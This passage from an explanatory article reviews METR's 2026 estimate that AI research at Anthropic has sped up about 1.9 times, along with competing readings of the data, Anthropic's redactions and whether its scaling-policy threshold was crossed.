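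METR also objected that the February report neglected acceleration before full automation. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people only choose the research direction, and progress could still speed up enormously. The April card does cover acceleration without full replacement, but this example fits neither of the routes Anthropic describes. The AI would not replace the senior researchers who set direction, and its skills would be much broader than a narrow speciality.

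Anthropic gave METR private material, including the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and results from the capabilities index. METR thought this material made a high risk less likely, but still considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research. Mythos Preview had no such public record, since only Anthropic and its partners could use it.

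## Later measurements and METR's inspection of Anthropic's data

The faster pace continued after Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5 was on the same trend line in July 2026, and in November METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

In the meantime, Anthropic had published several assessments of its own. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" based on leading indicators, which should change before benchmark scores do. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the report as fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speedup, although AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

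On 1 September, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. In it, Anthropic judges the model's ability to speed up research to be "in line with current trends". This offers limited reassurance, because the trend itself may be approaching the threshold.

Anthropic published two more system cards before METR's report. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5×, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7×. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The fullest account of the data is METR's *Independent Assessment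 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Document | Acceleration | Method and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | Less than 2× | Leading indicators. AI did not start the 2025 speedup but helped to sustain it |
| 1 September | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 card | "In line with current trends" | Model well below human researchers, risk low |
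| September | Opus 5.5 card, as reported by Mowshowitz | At least 1.5× | A minimum |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 card, as reported by Infobae | 1.7× | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| 5 November | METR | 1.9× (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI with unreleased models. AI probably caused most of the current acceleration |

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held around 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site.

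Reports of the assessment give three ranges that mean different things. The 95% confidence interval for the growth of AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own judgement about the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks is wider, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Mowshowitz calls this second range a confidence interval, but METR attaches no probability to it in the passage he quotes. The third range, 1.1 to 2.9, is the spread of results when METR varied its analysis, and only Bot Mutiny reports it. At least one defensible version of the analysis therefore shows almost no acceleration, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that almost every version came out at around twice the old pace.

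METR's breakpoint falls about a month before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic used as the breakpoint for the lower of its April ratios, 1.86. The late slopes also agree. Anthropic's April chart showed 28.8 points a year after Opus 4.5, and the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's graph as showing about 29 after October 2025. The index has changed since April, so the match could be partly luck. Still, another half-year of models has supported the low end of Anthropic's range but not the high end, which depended on a two-month window.

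The longer window also makes the ratio less sensitive to errors in the last model's score. A one-point error changes the ratio by about 0.07 with a full-year window, compared with 0.4 for the shortest window in April.

Nobody outside Anthropic can test the last models, however. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Model 4 probably matters most because it comes last. Two of the other internal data points share dates with public models and beat them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay converts to about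 three weeks of progress at the new rate.

Dating older models by their public release and the newest ones by the end of training would also make the late slope too steep. If this moved the end of a one-year window six weeks earlier, the late slope would rise by about 13%, enough to raise a ratio of 1.7 to 1.9. Using the same kind of date for every model avoids this error.

In another check, METR included models from all developers and found a smaller acceleration of 1.4×, Bot Mutiny reports. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its real position, so part of the later rise was catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the catching-up explanation on public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it, according to Rodriguez.

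### A jump as well as a steeper line

The longer record distinguishes a one-time jump from a lasting change of slope better than the April data does. Mythos Preview's lead of about five months could produce a ratio of 3.6 over a two-month window, but only about 1.4 over a year. A fitted line could show somewhat more because the jump came around the middle of the year, but a jump of this size would still be unlikely to produce 1.9 by itself.

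A one-off jump could easily produce part of the measured acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Once he allows for that, Rodriguez reports, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This reading is hard to dismiss because, by the same rough arithmetic, a slope of 1.4 for the whole year plus the jump comes to about 1.8, well inside METR's interval.

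dprkay reached a similar view by redrawing METR's graph with Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well. The ratio becomes 1.69 if the steeper line starts ten weeks later, to allow for the time researchers need to learn to use a new model and train the next one. dprkay's best guess is that the pace really has reached about 2×, but only recently, after running at around 1.5× for much of 2026. These are lines drawn through a few points with large error bars, and dprkay lists plain noise among the possible explanations.

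METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. This bears on Ord's argument but doesn't settle it, because a single large run could fit a steady long-run trend in compute and still make one model much more capable than the last. If Mythos Preview was on the compute trend, dprkay suspects that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were substantially below it, which would explain why Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 so clearly.

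These estimates imply different gains in the next year's scores. If the old rate was about 15 points a year, the gain would be 29 points with METR's slope, 25 with dprkay's 1.63, and 21 with Ord's 1.4, barring another jump or further acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

In its summary, METR attributes "a majority" of today's acceleration to AI. The 80% figure repeated by Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) and other outlets is METR's best guess, and METR stresses how uncertain it is. It is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9 and the causes add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to without AI, and about 1.7 times as fast if AI were the only change.

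The guess applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim in April that human research had produced the bend. Rodriguez points out that the speedup began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, but this timing is weak evidence for AI's role if other causes were important then.

The better argument is that the pace stayed high. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but in Rodriguez's account of METR's reasoning they cannot explain why it lasted. Meanwhile, the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude carried out from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none early in the year to about a quarter in August. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant.

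Some of those staff favoured other explanations. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and that one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The fixed-power formula fitted to Anthropic's April figures converts a 12× uplift into about 1.6× progress, while Greenblatt's preferred exponents give about 2.9×. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

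### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld relevant data from METR because it considered the data too sensitive.

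Readers can still see the AECI graph, so most of the public argument has been about it. They can't follow most of the reasoning behind the 80%, see the forecasts for future models, or check the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of those limits changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

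Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in. Rodriguez reports that METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a flaw in the graph refutes METR, but readers have to trust evidence they cannot see. Even with access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about how to put it together.

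Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is "hard to say exactly". Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and suggested that Congress demand the full report.

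### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

METR also reviewed the August risk report, with access to an unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was therefore true of the central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to 2. METR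 concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

A ratio of 2 on AECI would not settle whether Anthropic's threshold had been met. Anthropic had updated the threshold by August, and as Zinner describes the policy, it compares current progress both with what the company would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest sustained progress without such help. METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, which METR says is possible, the same recent progress would give a lower ratio on Anthropic's test. The policy also doesn't require AI to have doubled the pace alone, only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

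Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15× to 1.3× during 2026, now says he was seriously wrong.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the system card, it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the card assesses one model and the filing assesses where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) objects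 to the card's verdict in a section whose heading begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling, which solves the problem that a slope shows an acceleration only afterwards. This problem had already occurred, as Anthropic's filings from 2 November onward acknowledge that the company had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until it had happened. But a decision based on forecasts is harder to check than one based on scores, and the filing does not name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

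McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood relative to the policy. The Mythos 5.2 card repeated that more would come soon. On 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom, and the latest entry on its policy page was still the August risk report.

### Benchmarks and real research work

All these estimates measure progress on tasks with clear goals and easily graded answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tasks are a poor guide to research, which is messier. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predicted. He also finds that the gap between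 the forecasts and the data is widening.

For a slope ratio, the widening of the gap matters more than its size. If AI did real research tasks half as well as benchmark tasks, but both improved at the same rate, the ratio would be unaffected. A doubling on AECI overstates the acceleration that matters for the feedback loop if real work improves more slowly. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published any that is comparably detailed, so he cannot show that real work has improved more slowly there.

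METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for much the same reason, but it thinks benchmarks could also understate acceleration. Rodriguez notes that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.
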